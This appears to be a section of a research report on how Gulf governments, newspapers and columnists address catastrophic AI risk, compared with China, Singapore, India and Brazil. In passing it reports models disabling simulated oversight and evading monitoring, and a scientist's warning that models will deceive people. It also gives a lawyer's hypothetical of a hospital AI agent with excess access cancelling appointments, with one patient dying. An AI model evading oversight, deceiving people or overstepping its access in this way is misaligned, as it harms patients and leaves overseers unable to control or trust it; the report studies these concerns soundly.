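Alghamdi's answer addresses familiar harms better than catastrophic ones. The Saudi measures he listed included the data protection law, the AI ethics principles, the new risk framework and basic AI training for more than a million people. These could all help a hospital use AI responsibly, but none would obviously stop an AI system that resisted being switched off.

Xinhua's English report, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026), quoted Alghamdi as wanting governance to be "inclusive, accountable and people centered", but left out his reference to fears about advanced AI. UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, came closer to the subject in the same article when she said that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI.

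Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE issued a joint statement after a closed-door meeting of ministers on 15 September. More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended the forum, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026), but only the three hosts issued the statement, so it does not commit the other governments that attended. Alghamdi co-chaired the meeting for Saudi Arabia and also chairs ICAIRE's board.

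The statement mainly called for stronger international cooperation on "ethical, safe and sustainable" AI, a phrase that the Senegalese state news agency translated into French in *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), published by allAfrica. The Saudi daily Al Yaum summarised the statement in almost the same terms, using copy from the state-run Saudi Press Agency (SPA). Neither of these summaries mentions extinction or loss of control, and Asharq Al-Awsat's doesn't either. The full statement may cover those risks under safety. But a reader who saw only the summaries would have no reason to connect the meeting in Riyadh with the warnings from California that the same newspapers were carrying.

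Six days later, the UAE and Bahrain joined the call for control, which is far more direct about the problem. Subject matter may explain part of the difference, since UNESCO's work on AI ethics covers education, culture, gender and human rights, while the Finnish text was about frontier models from the start.

### What Saudi and Emirati readers learned

Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration* (2023) told Saudi readers that their government had endorsed a warning of catastrophe, and that AI carried "potentially catastrophic risks and unintended consequences" for humanity. Much of the article came from the state-run Saudi Press Agency (SPA), which counts against the idea that Saudi authorities tried to conceal the subject.

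But the article does not explain how a catastrophe might happen. It omits the declaration's references to misuse, biotechnology and human control. Nearly half of it describes Alghamdi's meetings with officials from Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore and UNESCO. It also mentions the UN's development goals and Vision 2030, the Saudi plan to diversify the economy. A reader could easily conclude that the danger was serious but somebody else's problem, and that the summit was mainly an occasion for diplomacy.

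The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, gave readers in the UAE a fuller account the following May. Stickings described the Seoul pledge as an attempt to stop AI from taking "a dangerous turn". He also repeated a warning by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, about chemical and biological weapons and out-of-control machines. The article named G42 and TII as signatories and Falcon as TII's model. It covered both home programmes and catastrophic risk, with no sign that this was difficult. But it falls short of a dispute over home programmes (level 3), because nobody in it asked whether either developer's models might become dangerous.

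SPA's account of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* was much vaguer than the coverage of Bletchley. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026* and Alriyadh Daily's article of the same title are nearly identical. They give four main messages:

- Regulation and science must keep pace with AI.
- Countries should invest in research that keeps AI systems under effective human oversight.
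- Governments should coordinate their standards.
- People should share the benefits of AI fairly.

Bengio and colleagues described models that disabled simulated oversight and companies that could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The Saudi articles mention neither finding. Their point about human oversight does touch on loss of control, but the English text calls the necessary work "safety and technical compliance research". "Compliance" may be a poor translation of "alignment". If so, the translation made one of the review's most important ideas sound like routine administration.

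The headline also says that Saudi Arabia took part in "drafting", which sounds like a larger role than the panel's job of advising the chair. Alriyadh Daily adds that the work affirms the kingdom's "leading role" in responsible innovation, a phrase that Asharq Al-Awsat leaves out. Both articles end with Vision 2030 and the kingdom's part in shaping the global future of AI. They promote Saudi Arabia's participation far more than the findings that Albalawi's panel was supposed to share.

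National pride alone does not explain why SPA left out the details. The UK government's press release on the Bletchley Declaration, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), praised Britain's leadership at length, but it also quoted the sentence on catastrophic harm in full and explained that the risks came from misuse and problems of control.

### Concern, standing and American chips

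Gulf governments and companies may have signed these texts because they fear a catastrophe, want a higher standing abroad, or need American chips and partners. They may have more than one of these motives, and a signature alone does not show which. Officials' stated reasons are better evidence, and so are commitments that serve some of these purposes better than others.

Saudi officials openly want international standing. In August 2026 the culture minister said that hosting the UNESCO forum reflected the kingdom's "advanced position" internationally, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Global Standing, Culture Minister Says* (2026). The cabinet used nearly the same words the next day, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. After the forum, ICAIRE repeated the point in the headline of an Arab News report by Hassan (2026), *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum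 affirms its advanced standing*. This desire for standing helps to explain why reports for a domestic audience concentrate on who attended and who led, though it does not mean that Saudi officials are indifferent to the risks.

Access to American technology is a more plausible motive for G42. From 2023, American companies needed licences to export their best AI chips to the Gulf, and American officials worried that the chips or the knowledge behind them might reach China. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, a month before G42 signed the Seoul commitments. The press release on G42's framework also lists Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as partners. If G42 wants to look trustworthy to these partners, it has good reason to adopt the same safety policies as they do.

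The timing is only circumstantial evidence, though. Washington's main worry was China, and a threshold for biological knowledge does not prevent chip smuggling. By the time G42 published its framework in February 2025, Donald Trump had also revoked the American order requiring safety reports from developers of powerful models, so a safety policy probably counted for less in Washington than it would have a year earlier.

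The call of September 2026 fits the chip motive even less well. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign it, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The UAE was asking for mandatory tests and possibly a new international institution without the United States, its most important technology partner. It may have wanted good relations with the Europeans or a voice in any new institution. Real concern about AI is at least as good an explanation, particularly since Emirati officials had asked for international oversight before this was a popular position.

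There is also some evidence of concern inside G42. The company consulted METR and SaferAI, chose specific dangers and built a platform to test for them, which is more than it needed to do for good publicity. But it has not yet had to publicly give up anything valuable, such as a profitable model or a large customer, because of a safety threshold, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much the framework would restrain it.

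Even promises made for show can be useful later. The UAE has publicly called for independent testing of frontier models, and TII has promised to publish its limits. A journalist in Dubai could quote both and ask whether anyone outside TII had tested the latest Falcon model before its release. The question would concern a domestic programme and a possible catastrophe, but it would start from official policy instead of contradicting it.

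## Who in the Gulf does warn of catastrophe?

Newspapers in at least four Gulf states have printed opinion columns on whether AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Most appeared in the seven weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and a few are more thoughtful than the news reports they followed. But there is no known clear case of a writer in the Gulf arguing that Humain, G42, TII or another AI programme in the region adds to the danger. When the columnists write about their own region, they tend to discuss fraud, hospital records, culture or the consequences of falling behind.

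### Fawzia Rashid and the "satanic system"

Fawzia Rashid, a Bahraini novelist, wrote in her Akhbar Al Khaleej column "A Changing World" on 21 September 2026 that AI might end humanity. She began by citing Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American scientist who, by her account, warned in 1995 against assuming that AI thinks as people do. She also cited warnings from Anthropic researchers and reports that AI systems, including Google's Gemini, had begun to evade human monitoring.

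She also cited King Charles, who had just told AI executives that the technology could threaten human existence if it fell into the wrong hands. He was warning about misuse, whereas Rashid mostly fears that machines will come to rule people.

She blames the people who fund the technology, naming Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman, and asks what use Musk's warnings are when he keeps funding what he warns about. That is a reasonable question, but she also attributes the danger partly to a "satanic system" that wants machines to control humanity.

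She explained this idea in Akhbar Al Khaleej on 6 October. She wrote that God made people his stewards on earth, and that Satan's followers are using AI to take away people's free will and to prove that they can build something superior to God's creation. Unlike the official religious statements, she uses *khilafa*, or stewardship, to warn about AI. Rashid also wrote that everything remains in God's hands, but she was evidently still alarmed.

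She offers no evidence of a plot, and rivalry between companies and between great powers, which she also mentions, is enough to explain the race. The theory also makes remedies look pointless, because people who wanted machines to take over would be unlikely to submit their models for testing.

Blaming foreigners probably made the columns easier to publish. Bahrain has a small AI sector, so the columnist had little to criticise at home, and her alarm did not contradict official policy. Bahrain's foreign minister joined the international call for control of frontier AI on the day her first column appeared.

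### A lawyer's questions in a Saudi newspaper

Five days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, the Saudi daily Okaz published a column by Firas Trabulsi that took the warning seriously without mentioning Satan. Its headline applies to Amodei a phrase from the Quran's story of Joseph, in which a member of a woman's own household gives the evidence that exposes her. People can dismiss an opponent of AI as afraid of the future, or a politician as ignorant of technology, but Amodei runs one of the companies that build the most advanced models.

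Trabulsi worries that an AI system's abilities may grow faster than the limits people have set on it, though he says talk of machines turning evil belongs in films. When AI only answered questions, the main worry was whether the answers were right. Once it can open programs, handle data and carry out a series of steps, people also need to know what it can do, who gave it permission and who will stop it if it goes too far.

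He then considers legal liability, which normally requires an act, a person responsible, harm and a causal link between them. Suppose a hospital in Riyadh tells an AI agent to shorten its waiting lists. The agent cancels the appointments of patients it expects not to turn up, and one of them dies. One company developed the model and another supplied it. The hospital's managers set the goal but not the method, and its computer department gave the agent more access than it needed. Trabulsi lists these four kinds of party and asks who is liable if each contributed only part of the cause. He wants lawmakers to decide before such harm happens.

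Clear liability would give all four a reason to be careful. But for catastrophic risk, Trabulsi's question about who stops the agent is more important. He also warns against exaggeration, writing that the resignations and incidents at AI companies do not prove that a catastrophe is imminent.

This is local opinion on the danger in general (level 2). His questions would apply to Aramco's plan to use Humain's services across its industrial operations, but he asks them about AI agents everywhere.

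Other Saudi publications took up the subject. In October, Okaz ran a column by Hassan Al-Shamrani headlined "Will AI wipe out humanity?" The Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla had asked nearly the same question in September and suggested that the race to develop AI might be more dangerous than the machines.

Saudi readers had encountered the idea before 2026. In *Will artificial intelligence turn against us?* (2017), Fahad Amer Al-Ahmadi, a columnist for the Saudi newspaper Al-Riyadh, wrote that if smart machines slipped out of human control, "humans might become slaves of another species". His warning appeared almost five years before the release of ChatGPT.

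### Oman's columnists

The Oman Observer, an English-language daily, ran at least four columns on the dangers of AI that autumn, besides the AFP explainer it printed on 15 September. In *Knowing AI's limits before it's too late*, Mehta (2026) discussed two recent events that she thought sounded close to science fiction. A day later, Al Zidjaly (2026) wrote directly about Coxon's resignation in *AI extinction warning sparks global debate over trust, regulation*, and described how Coxon's post had turned a technical debate into "international public anxiety".

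The other two followed in late October. Petersen (2026) told readers in *AI... sci-fi's scariest prediction!* that he used AI sparingly because he did not trust it. Al Yahyai (2026) opened *AI gone rogue... are we losing control of it* with systems that already choose what people see on social media, drive cars and monitor bank transactions. Those are examples of people handing decisions to software, and only some could lead to a system that nobody can stop.

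The Oman Observer had published a fuller argument around 2023. *Warnings about Artificial intelligence* repeats the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's question of how people could control something more intelligent than they are. Its writer claims to have long been familiar with the mathematics of AI and expects machines to rival human thinking in general. The article says that science will keep advancing whatever happens, so the main problem is politics. It argues that governments failed to control nuclear technology until the bombing of Hiroshima showed them the danger, and that they are now making the same mistake with AI.

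The comparison is a good argument against waiting for a disaster before writing rules. But it fits misuse better than loss of control, because the bomb did what the American government wanted. The article looks to the United Nations, Britain and the European Parliament for action, and does not mention AI in Oman.

Omani columnists may be freer to be gloomy about AI because their state's AI projects are small, but a handful of columns in one newspaper is too little evidence to establish this. Writers in Abu Dhabi, where the state has far more at stake, have also addressed the subject. On 26 October the government-owned daily Al-Ittihad published a column of fewer than 200 words by Ali bin Salem Al Kaabi, headlined "The risks of AI". Al Kaabi argued that progress will take its natural course, and that humanity would not have advanced at all if it had met every invention with suspicion. He wrote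 that people only need to stay alert to avoid losing control, but did not explain what an alert person should do. His position resembles that of the UAE's minister for AI.

### Foreign names on the opinion pages

Majid Rafizadeh wrote about superintelligence twice for Arab News, a Saudi newspaper. *AI: Humanity's greatest opportunity or its most dangerous gamble?* (Rafizadeh, 2026) appeared on 17 September, the same day as Trabulsi's column. In it, Rafizadeh asks what will happen if AI becomes better than people at improving itself, and the photo caption includes a call for "internationally coordinated safeguards" before the technology becomes hard to govern.

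Two weeks later, in the column *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, Rafizadeh (2026) called for more discussion of what advanced AI could do for people, such as solving problems that would otherwise take them centuries. Even so, according to the column's caption, scenarios of takeover and extinction "must be taken seriously".

The two columns are compatible, because self-improvement could let a system solve very hard problems and also become too capable for its overseers to control. The outcome would depend on whether developers could align the system with human intentions, and Evan Hubinger had just said that Anthropic had no plan for that yet.

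The newspaper's author note describes Rafizadeh as a "Harvard-educated Iranian American political scientist" (for example, under *From classrooms to combat zones, the dual use of AI*) but does not say where he lives. Unless he lives in the Gulf, his columns are foreign warnings (level 1), even though a Saudi newspaper published them. Where he lives matters because a foreigner living in Riyadh could lose the right to stay, while a writer in America risks little more than losing a column.

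Editors also reprint foreign opinion columns. The Oman Observer printed two columns by the American journalist Thomas Friedman within a week, *Too late to stop the AI threat* (2026) and *It's time to cry wolf over AI* (2026).

Two years earlier, the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National had published a more detailed foreign warning, *We are at the make-or-break moment on AI regulation* (2024), by Michael Wade, a professor at the Swiss business school IMD. He wrote it after the UAE's minister for AI said that governments must not let AI "get out of hand". Wade had just launched the "AI Safety Clock", which stood at 29 minutes to midnight, a setting based on his judgement of the danger rather than on any measurement.

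Wade was most alarmed that AI systems might make unsupervised decisions about power grids or nuclear arsenals. He wanted an international body like those that oversee nuclear and chemical weapons, and a "kill-switch" for systems that behave dangerously. A switch would help with a system running in one place, but not with one that had already copied itself elsewhere. He told OpenAI and Google to put safety first, but did not mention G42 or TII, although he was writing for an Abu Dhabi newspaper.

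His professorship and research centre are named after Tonomus, a technology company owned by Neom, the Saudi state's huge development project. Gulf money therefore does not always discourage talk of uncontrolled AI, though he works in Switzerland and the same may not be true for people in the Gulf.

Visitors can also make such arguments in person. Atif Rashid, who edits the international news site Analyst News, spoke at a UN forum in Riyadh in December 2025. In UN News' *'We are the guinea pigs'* (2025), he urged governments and technology companies to slow down and treat AI as cautiously as untested medicine. His appeal was to governments in general, and he could leave Saudi Arabia afterwards.

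### What changes when the subject is the region

Some writers discuss a global catastrophe in one article and much milder problems when they write about the Arab world. Mohammed Alqarni, an academic and business consultant on AI, has written both kinds of article for Arab News. In *AI era can benefit from lessons of the nuclear arms race*, he points out that humanity has so far avoided a nuclear catastrophe and recommends global cooperation to keep AI from endangering people. *AI risks from an Arab world perspective*, published under the spelling Al-Qarni, recommends strong regulation, respect for local culture and a fair share of the economic benefits.

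Rafizadeh's advice changes more sharply. In *Middle Eastern states' action on AI will define their future*, he urges governments to pay for modern data centres and warns that if they delay, they will lose sovereignty and become economically irrelevant. He could support both data centres and international safeguards, but someone who calls AI a dangerous gamble might be expected to ask which AI systems the new data centres will run.

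On 24 October the Dubai daily Emarat Al Youm published a column by Kamal Abdel-Malek, a visiting researcher at Harvard, headlined "The AI catastrophe: is it too late to survive?" Abdel-Malek took the question from a Harvard article about disasters that people might cause with AI's help, and answered that there was still time. He wanted independent tests before release, models that refuse harmful requests, and a requirement that companies report incidents, but he did not think the danger justified closing laboratories.

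For the Arab world, he proposed starting the discussion with essential services, hospital beds and bank accounts. His examples were a hacker who uses AI to shut down a hospital's network, a cloned voice that tricks a family out of its savings, and a fake recording that sets two communities against each other. The last could lead to many deaths in a divided country, but all three are much less severe than the catastrophe in the headline.

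Columnists may change the subject in this way for reasons other than fear. Like the officials who write AI ethics principles, they have good reason to put nearer harms first, because a hospital in Sharjah is far more likely to suffer a cyberattack this year than to be involved in a loss of control over AI.

A writer who mentions both catastrophe and a Gulf government's work on AI may still present the government as part of the solution. In Asharq Al-Awsat, Ameen reported fears that AI could become the most destructive force in history. He welcomed an AI summit in Riyadh, saying it came at a crucial moment, and described AI as a tool that needs human guidance to keep it from becoming a catastrophe.

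Mishal Kanoo, who chairs the Kanoo Group, a conglomerate based in the UAE and Oman, came closest to criticising a domestic AI programme. In *The rise of AI poses dangers the Gulf cannot ignore* (2025), he objected to the billions that companies "including here in the UAE" were spending on data centres, and described the environmental damage and energy use as enormous.

Kanoo's best example of danger was a chatbot that was asked which festival takes precedence if Eid al-Fitr and Eid al-Adha fall on the same day. The two are more than two months apart, but the chatbot answered confidently and cited scholars. He feared similar mistakes in medicine, law and geopolitics, and said the world was heading towards "something potentially sinister" if nobody restrained AI, but did not explain what. The article links a home programme to real harms, but not to mass death or a system that escapes control,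 so it falls short of level 3.

### Placing the voices

The table leaves out the writers whose argument is known only in outline.

| Writer | Outlet and date | Main danger | Proposed answer | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Ahmadi | Al Arabiya English, December 2017 | Machines outside human control | None stated | 2 |
| Unnamed writer | Oman Observer, around 2023 | AI more intelligent than people | Firm political decisions | 2 |
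| Wade | The National, October 2024 | AI in control of infrastructure | International body, kill-switch | 1 |
| Kanoo | AGBI, December 2025 | Errors, energy use, lost jobs | Wiser regulation | Short of 3 |
| Trabulsi | Okaz, September 2026 | Agents that exceed their limits | Liability law before the harm | 2 |
| Rafizadeh | Arab News, September 2026 | AI that improves itself | International safeguards | Probably 1 |
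| Rashid | Akhbar Al Khaleej, September 2026 | Machines that rule or destroy humanity | None stated | 2 |
| Abdel-Malek | Emarat Al Youm, October 2026 | Disasters through misuse | Independent tests, incident reports | 1 or 2 |
| Al Kaabi | Al-Ittihad, October 2026 | Control slipping away | Alertness | 2 |

Most of these writers had some protection. Wade worked abroad, Rashid blamed foreigners, Trabulsi wrote about AI agents in general, and Al Kaabi's opinion was close to his government's. Kanoo is a prominent businessman, and his group reposted the article on its blog, which suggests it saw little danger in his criticism. None of this proves that the writers chose their words out of caution. Rashid seems to believe what she writes about Satan, and a lawyer's questions about liability are naturally general.

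Exile and rights groups find it easier to criticize Gulf AI companies by name. For example, the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *In the "AI race" human rights should not be left behind* (2025) discusses Humain, though on human rights grounds.

### Scientists, authors and safety research

Two of the best-known AI figures with Gulf connections disagree about the danger. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German pioneer of neural networks, became head of the AI initiative at KAUST, a Saudi research university, in 2021. He has rejected fears that AI will wipe out humanity. Mo Gawdat, an Egyptian former Google executive who has lived in Dubai, argued in a 2021 book that machines will become far more intelligent than people and will learn their values from how people behave. Schmidhuber had an international reputation before he moved to Saudi Arabia, and both men address a worldwide audience.

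Residents of the Gulf can also sign open letters, such as the 2023 appeals or the 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. Their signatures count as local opinion, but they add little to public debate if nobody there hears about them.

Technical research on AI safety is different from a public warning. Abdel-Malek wanted researchers who know Arabic and its dialects to design safety tests for the language, and researchers at MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi, have already published sets of harmful questions in Arabic for such tests. A tester puts the questions to a model and counts how often it refuses to answer. The language matters because a model that refuses to explain in English how to make a poison might explain it in a dialect that its developers hardly tested.

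Researchers can do this work without any opinion on extinction. Eric Xing dismissed the idea while he was president of MBZUAI, and G42 tests models for chemical and biological dangers without telling the public that a disaster is likely. The results could still inform a debate about domestic AI programmes. If a team in Abu Dhabi found that a Falcon model answered a tenth of the dangerous questions in Gulf Arabic, it would have evidence about whether a domestic system could contribute to a catastrophe. Most residents would learn of the finding only if a newspaper reported it.

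## Do the explanations hold up against other countries?

China and Singapore both have some form of censorship, a state-directed economy and official enthusiasm for AI, yet officials and scientists in both have spoken publicly about people losing control of AI. These conditions therefore do not always lead to silence about catastrophic risk. A shortage of local laboratories, experts and campaign groups fits the comparisons better. If that is the cause, the Gulf's silence would be fairly ordinary, at least until 2026. But the comparisons cover only a few countries, which differ in many other ways, so they can weaken an explanation more easily than they can establish one.

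### China discusses loss of control despite censorship

If press control alone kept catastrophic AI risk out of public discussion, China should discuss it no more than the Gulf states do. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) ranked China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025, below all six Gulf states.

China's government has publicly addressed catastrophic AI risk. A national AI safety framework, released in September 2024 under the internet regulator's guidance, acknowledged that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A year later the regulator released an expanded version, which acknowledged the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. The new version also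 warned that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and proposed keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank.

The Chinese framework is non-binding guidance, like most of the Gulf's AI principles, so a lack of legal force cannot explain why the Gulf texts contain so little about AI escaping control.

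China's leaders have taken up the subject too. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned a World Economic Forum meeting of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Star's *Li: AI governance needed* (2026). Three weeks later Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at a German institute that studies China, described this as Xi's first known reference specifically to losing control of AI. Arcesati added in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or cybersecurity. It is unclear whether the leadership worries about misaligned models in the way AI safety researchers do.

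Some Chinese scientists have been less ambiguous. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and the state-backed Global Times published the speech. Zeng also signed both of that year's open appeals. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". These examples come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American group that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence. The group selected statements that show a Chinese wish to cooperate, so the memo is a poor guide to what most Chinese scientists think.

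Zeng and Yao help lead China's AI safety institute, CnAISDA. A small group of experts with good contacts abroad built it after the Bletchley summit, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, an earlier Carnegie Endowment study (2025). They designed it to suit Chinese politics, in which AI safety ranked below economic growth. Saudi Arabia and the UAE also attended the summit, but no group of scientists in either country is known to have built a similar institute.

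Chinese experts even disagree in public about how urgent the danger is. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reported that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the regulator's website that the national framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival. The state-run China Daily (2025) reported his view.

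The Chinese press at first treated the September 2026 warnings much as Gulf newspapers did. The Global Times relayed a report from the American site Axios under a headline about AI destroying humanity (translated in Cowhig, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026). The tone changed when Dario Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with a call to restrict Chinese AI. The Global Times counted 12 mentions of China in his essay and quoted an industry observer who called his argument "groundless" (*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). An editorial described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026), and China's foreign ministry also objected (Associated Press, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026). Chinese editors can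 evidently publish warnings that American AI might kill everyone, but are much less free to argue that China should build less AI in response.

Even so, people in China do discuss the risks of Chinese AI. On 30 September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* ran an article headlined "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?" Someone in Abu Dhabi could ask the same about Falcon. But the newsletter is in English, so many of its readers are probably abroad, and *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) points out that the Communist Party's plans for AI still constrain scientists and companies. The Chinese case shows that censorship does not always produce silence, though it may still make criticism of a country's own AI programmes rarer and more polite.

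Xi's mention of the subject doesn't seem to have made it safe to discuss, since Zeng spoke about it three years earlier. In the UAE, the minister for AI warned of a "big catastrophe" in 2023 without starting much of a debate.

### Singapore chose safety as a speciality

If being a small, rich state that directs its economy and invests heavily in AI explained why the Gulf rarely debates catastrophic AI risk, Singapore should rarely debate it either. One party has governed Singapore since independence. The state investment fund Temasek owns the parent company of the broadcaster CNA, and the publisher of The Straits Times receives government money. RSF ranked Singapore 123rd for press freedom in 2025, below Qatar. People in Singapore use AI about as much as people in the UAE do.

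Yet Singapore has made AI safety part of its foreign and research policy. It designated a national AI Safety Institute in 2024. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments to agree on priorities for safety research, according to the resulting document, Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The document has sections on assessing the risk of losing control of AI and on testing for dangerous capabilities. A second edition followed in 2026.

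Singapore's ministers responded to the warnings of September 2026 both at home and abroad. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, suggested that AI might need safety rules like those of civil aviation (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). On 22 September, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong posted on social media that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight" when he joined the same international call as the UAE and Bahrain (AsiaOne, 2026, *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control*).

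Teo returned to the subject on 2 October, saying that Singapore needed several lines of defence against AI that people misuse or that goes rogue. She said AI companies' own safeguards were insufficient, partly because anyone can download an open model and run it without them (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*). Six days later, the UAE's minister for AI told CNBC that people were greatly exaggerating what AI could do. Both governments had signed the same text and both want their economies to benefit from AI, so a state's economic interest in AI does not determine how its ministers talk about the danger.

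Singapore's newspapers had their own staff write about the subject. In *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, Lee (2026) discussed biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous drones, and noted that making a biological weapon still takes expert skill. Three days later, in *A normie’s guide to understanding the global AI safety debate*, Jaipragas (2026) explained the jargon for ordinary citizens and argued for "sensible guard rails".

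Other articles came from abroad, as in the Gulf. CNA reprinted Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* (2026) from Bloomberg Opinion. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) is by the British journalist John Thornhill. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (2026) is a professor's commentary on five scenarios.

The headlines and summaries of these articles do not suggest that Singapore's own AI projects might contribute to a catastrophe. The closest is a minister's statement to parliament in early October that the government was running trials of AI agents and strengthening its rules for them (CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026)). The safety institute also spends much of its time on everyday harms. In a joint test with South Korea, it gave agents 12 routine office and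 customer-service tasks and found that they could finish the work and still mishandle private data, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Singapore discusses the general danger of AI much more than the Gulf states do, but it may not argue any more about its own AI programmes. The state also started much of the discussion. In a state-led society, public debate may depend heavily on whether the government sees an advantage in it. Singapore's government has an obvious one, because the country can't compete with American and Chinese laboratories but can host their scientists.

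Singapore has no oil and taxes its citizens, so it cannot test the rentier state theory. Norway is a better case because it has large oil revenues and a huge sovereign fund. It led the September call for control of AI with Finland, so oil money alone evidently doesn't make a country indifferent to AI risk. But Norway was a democracy with strong unions and parties long before it found oil, so it doesn't rule out the more plausible version of the theory, in which oil matters because it kept independent organisations from forming.

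### India, Brazil and the limits of a free press

Neither India nor Brazil has had a lively debate about catastrophic AI risk, although both have elections, opposition parties and many private newspapers, and both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. This suggests that a free press is not enough to start a debate. India is weaker evidence for this than Brazil, because RSF ranked it 151st for press freedom in 2025, below Qatar, Kuwait and Oman, while Brazil was 63rd.

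The best evidence on India is Piper and Pearman's comparison of English-language news, in which Indian outlets warned about AI less often than Gulf ones did, even though Indian outlets are not obliged to praise data centres. But the comparison included warnings of every kind and covered news only up to September 2024. The Indian government, which did not join the September call, has also shown more interest in access to AI than in catastrophic risk.

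No similar count seems to exist for Brazil. Its Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 after a long public argument, in which copyright and discrimination were much more prominent than extinction. This suggests that a country with a fairly free press and an active parliament can have a real dispute about AI that is still mostly about more immediate harms.

Both findings could be wrong. Most Indians read the news in Hindi or another Indian language and Brazilians read it in Portuguese, so researchers who work in English could have missed a lively debate. They could also have missed one in Arabic.

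### Kuwait and Qatar have produced no known columns

The six Gulf states share many laws, news agencies and habits, which makes comparisons among them cleaner in some ways. If press freedom mattered most, Qatar should have the most local opinion on catastrophic risk and Saudi Arabia the least. The table sets RSF's 2026 ranking beside the opinion columns known from that autumn, leaving out reprints from foreign newspapers. Some of the columnists live outside the Gulf.| State | RSF rank, 2026 | State AI programme | Known columns, autumn 2026 |
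|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 75 | Growing | None |
| Oman | 127 | Small | At least 4 |
| Kuwait | 136 | Small | None |
| UAE | 158 | Very large | 2 |
| Bahrain | 170 | Small | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 176 | Very large | At least 4 |

The pattern is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from press freedom. It is weak evidence, because Saudi Arabia has more than ten times Qatar's population and publishes several newspapers that are easy to search, and a single Qatari column would change the pattern. Still, nothing here supports the idea that local opinion on AI appears wherever the press is a little freer.

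The size of a country's AI programme does not explain the pattern either. Oman and Kuwait both have small programmes, but only Omani columnists are known to have written about catastrophic AI risk. The difference could be due to one Oman Observer editor's interest in the subject.

Kuwait should be the Gulf state most likely to debate AI risk, because it has private daily newspapers and a history of members of parliament questioning ministers. But by September 2026, it had been without a parliament for more than two years. A fairer test is the year after the warnings of spring 2023, when the assembly still existed. A researcher could read its records from that year in a few days to see whether any member asked about AI.

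Qatar's Al Jazeera has no stake in Humain or G42, and it criticised the Saudi and Emirati governments freely during the boycott of Qatar from 2017 to 2021. If ownership were the only obstacle, Al Jazeera could have asked whether Abu Dhabi's models are safe, but no such report has come to light. Qatar has repaired relations with its neighbours since the boycott and may not want to provoke them. It is at least as likely that nobody at Al Jazeera thought of AI in Abu Dhabi as a possible source of catastrophe.

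### Is silence the normal case?

The simplest rival explanation is that the Gulf is like most other countries. Before 2026, on this view, people argued about catastrophic AI risk mainly in the few countries with leading laboratories and campaign groups, while people elsewhere read about it in the news, if at all. If so, countries without such laboratories should have little debate whatever their politics, and concern should grow as a country's own models approach the frontier.

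In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government for rules to slow AI development, according to a New York Times article that Cowhig reproduces in part. A country without such a company has no insiders to sign a letter or resign in protest, which could help explain why catastrophic risk is debated less there. India and Brazil have few such insiders, and both appear to have had fairly little debate about it. CARMA's worldwide figures, in which extinction was not a leading storyline, also fit this explanation.

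Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, wrote in DigiChina's forum that Chinese officials treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while China's own models lagged, and paid it more attention as those models caught up. Lu leaves open whether officials are more worried or just want to look responsible to foreign customers.

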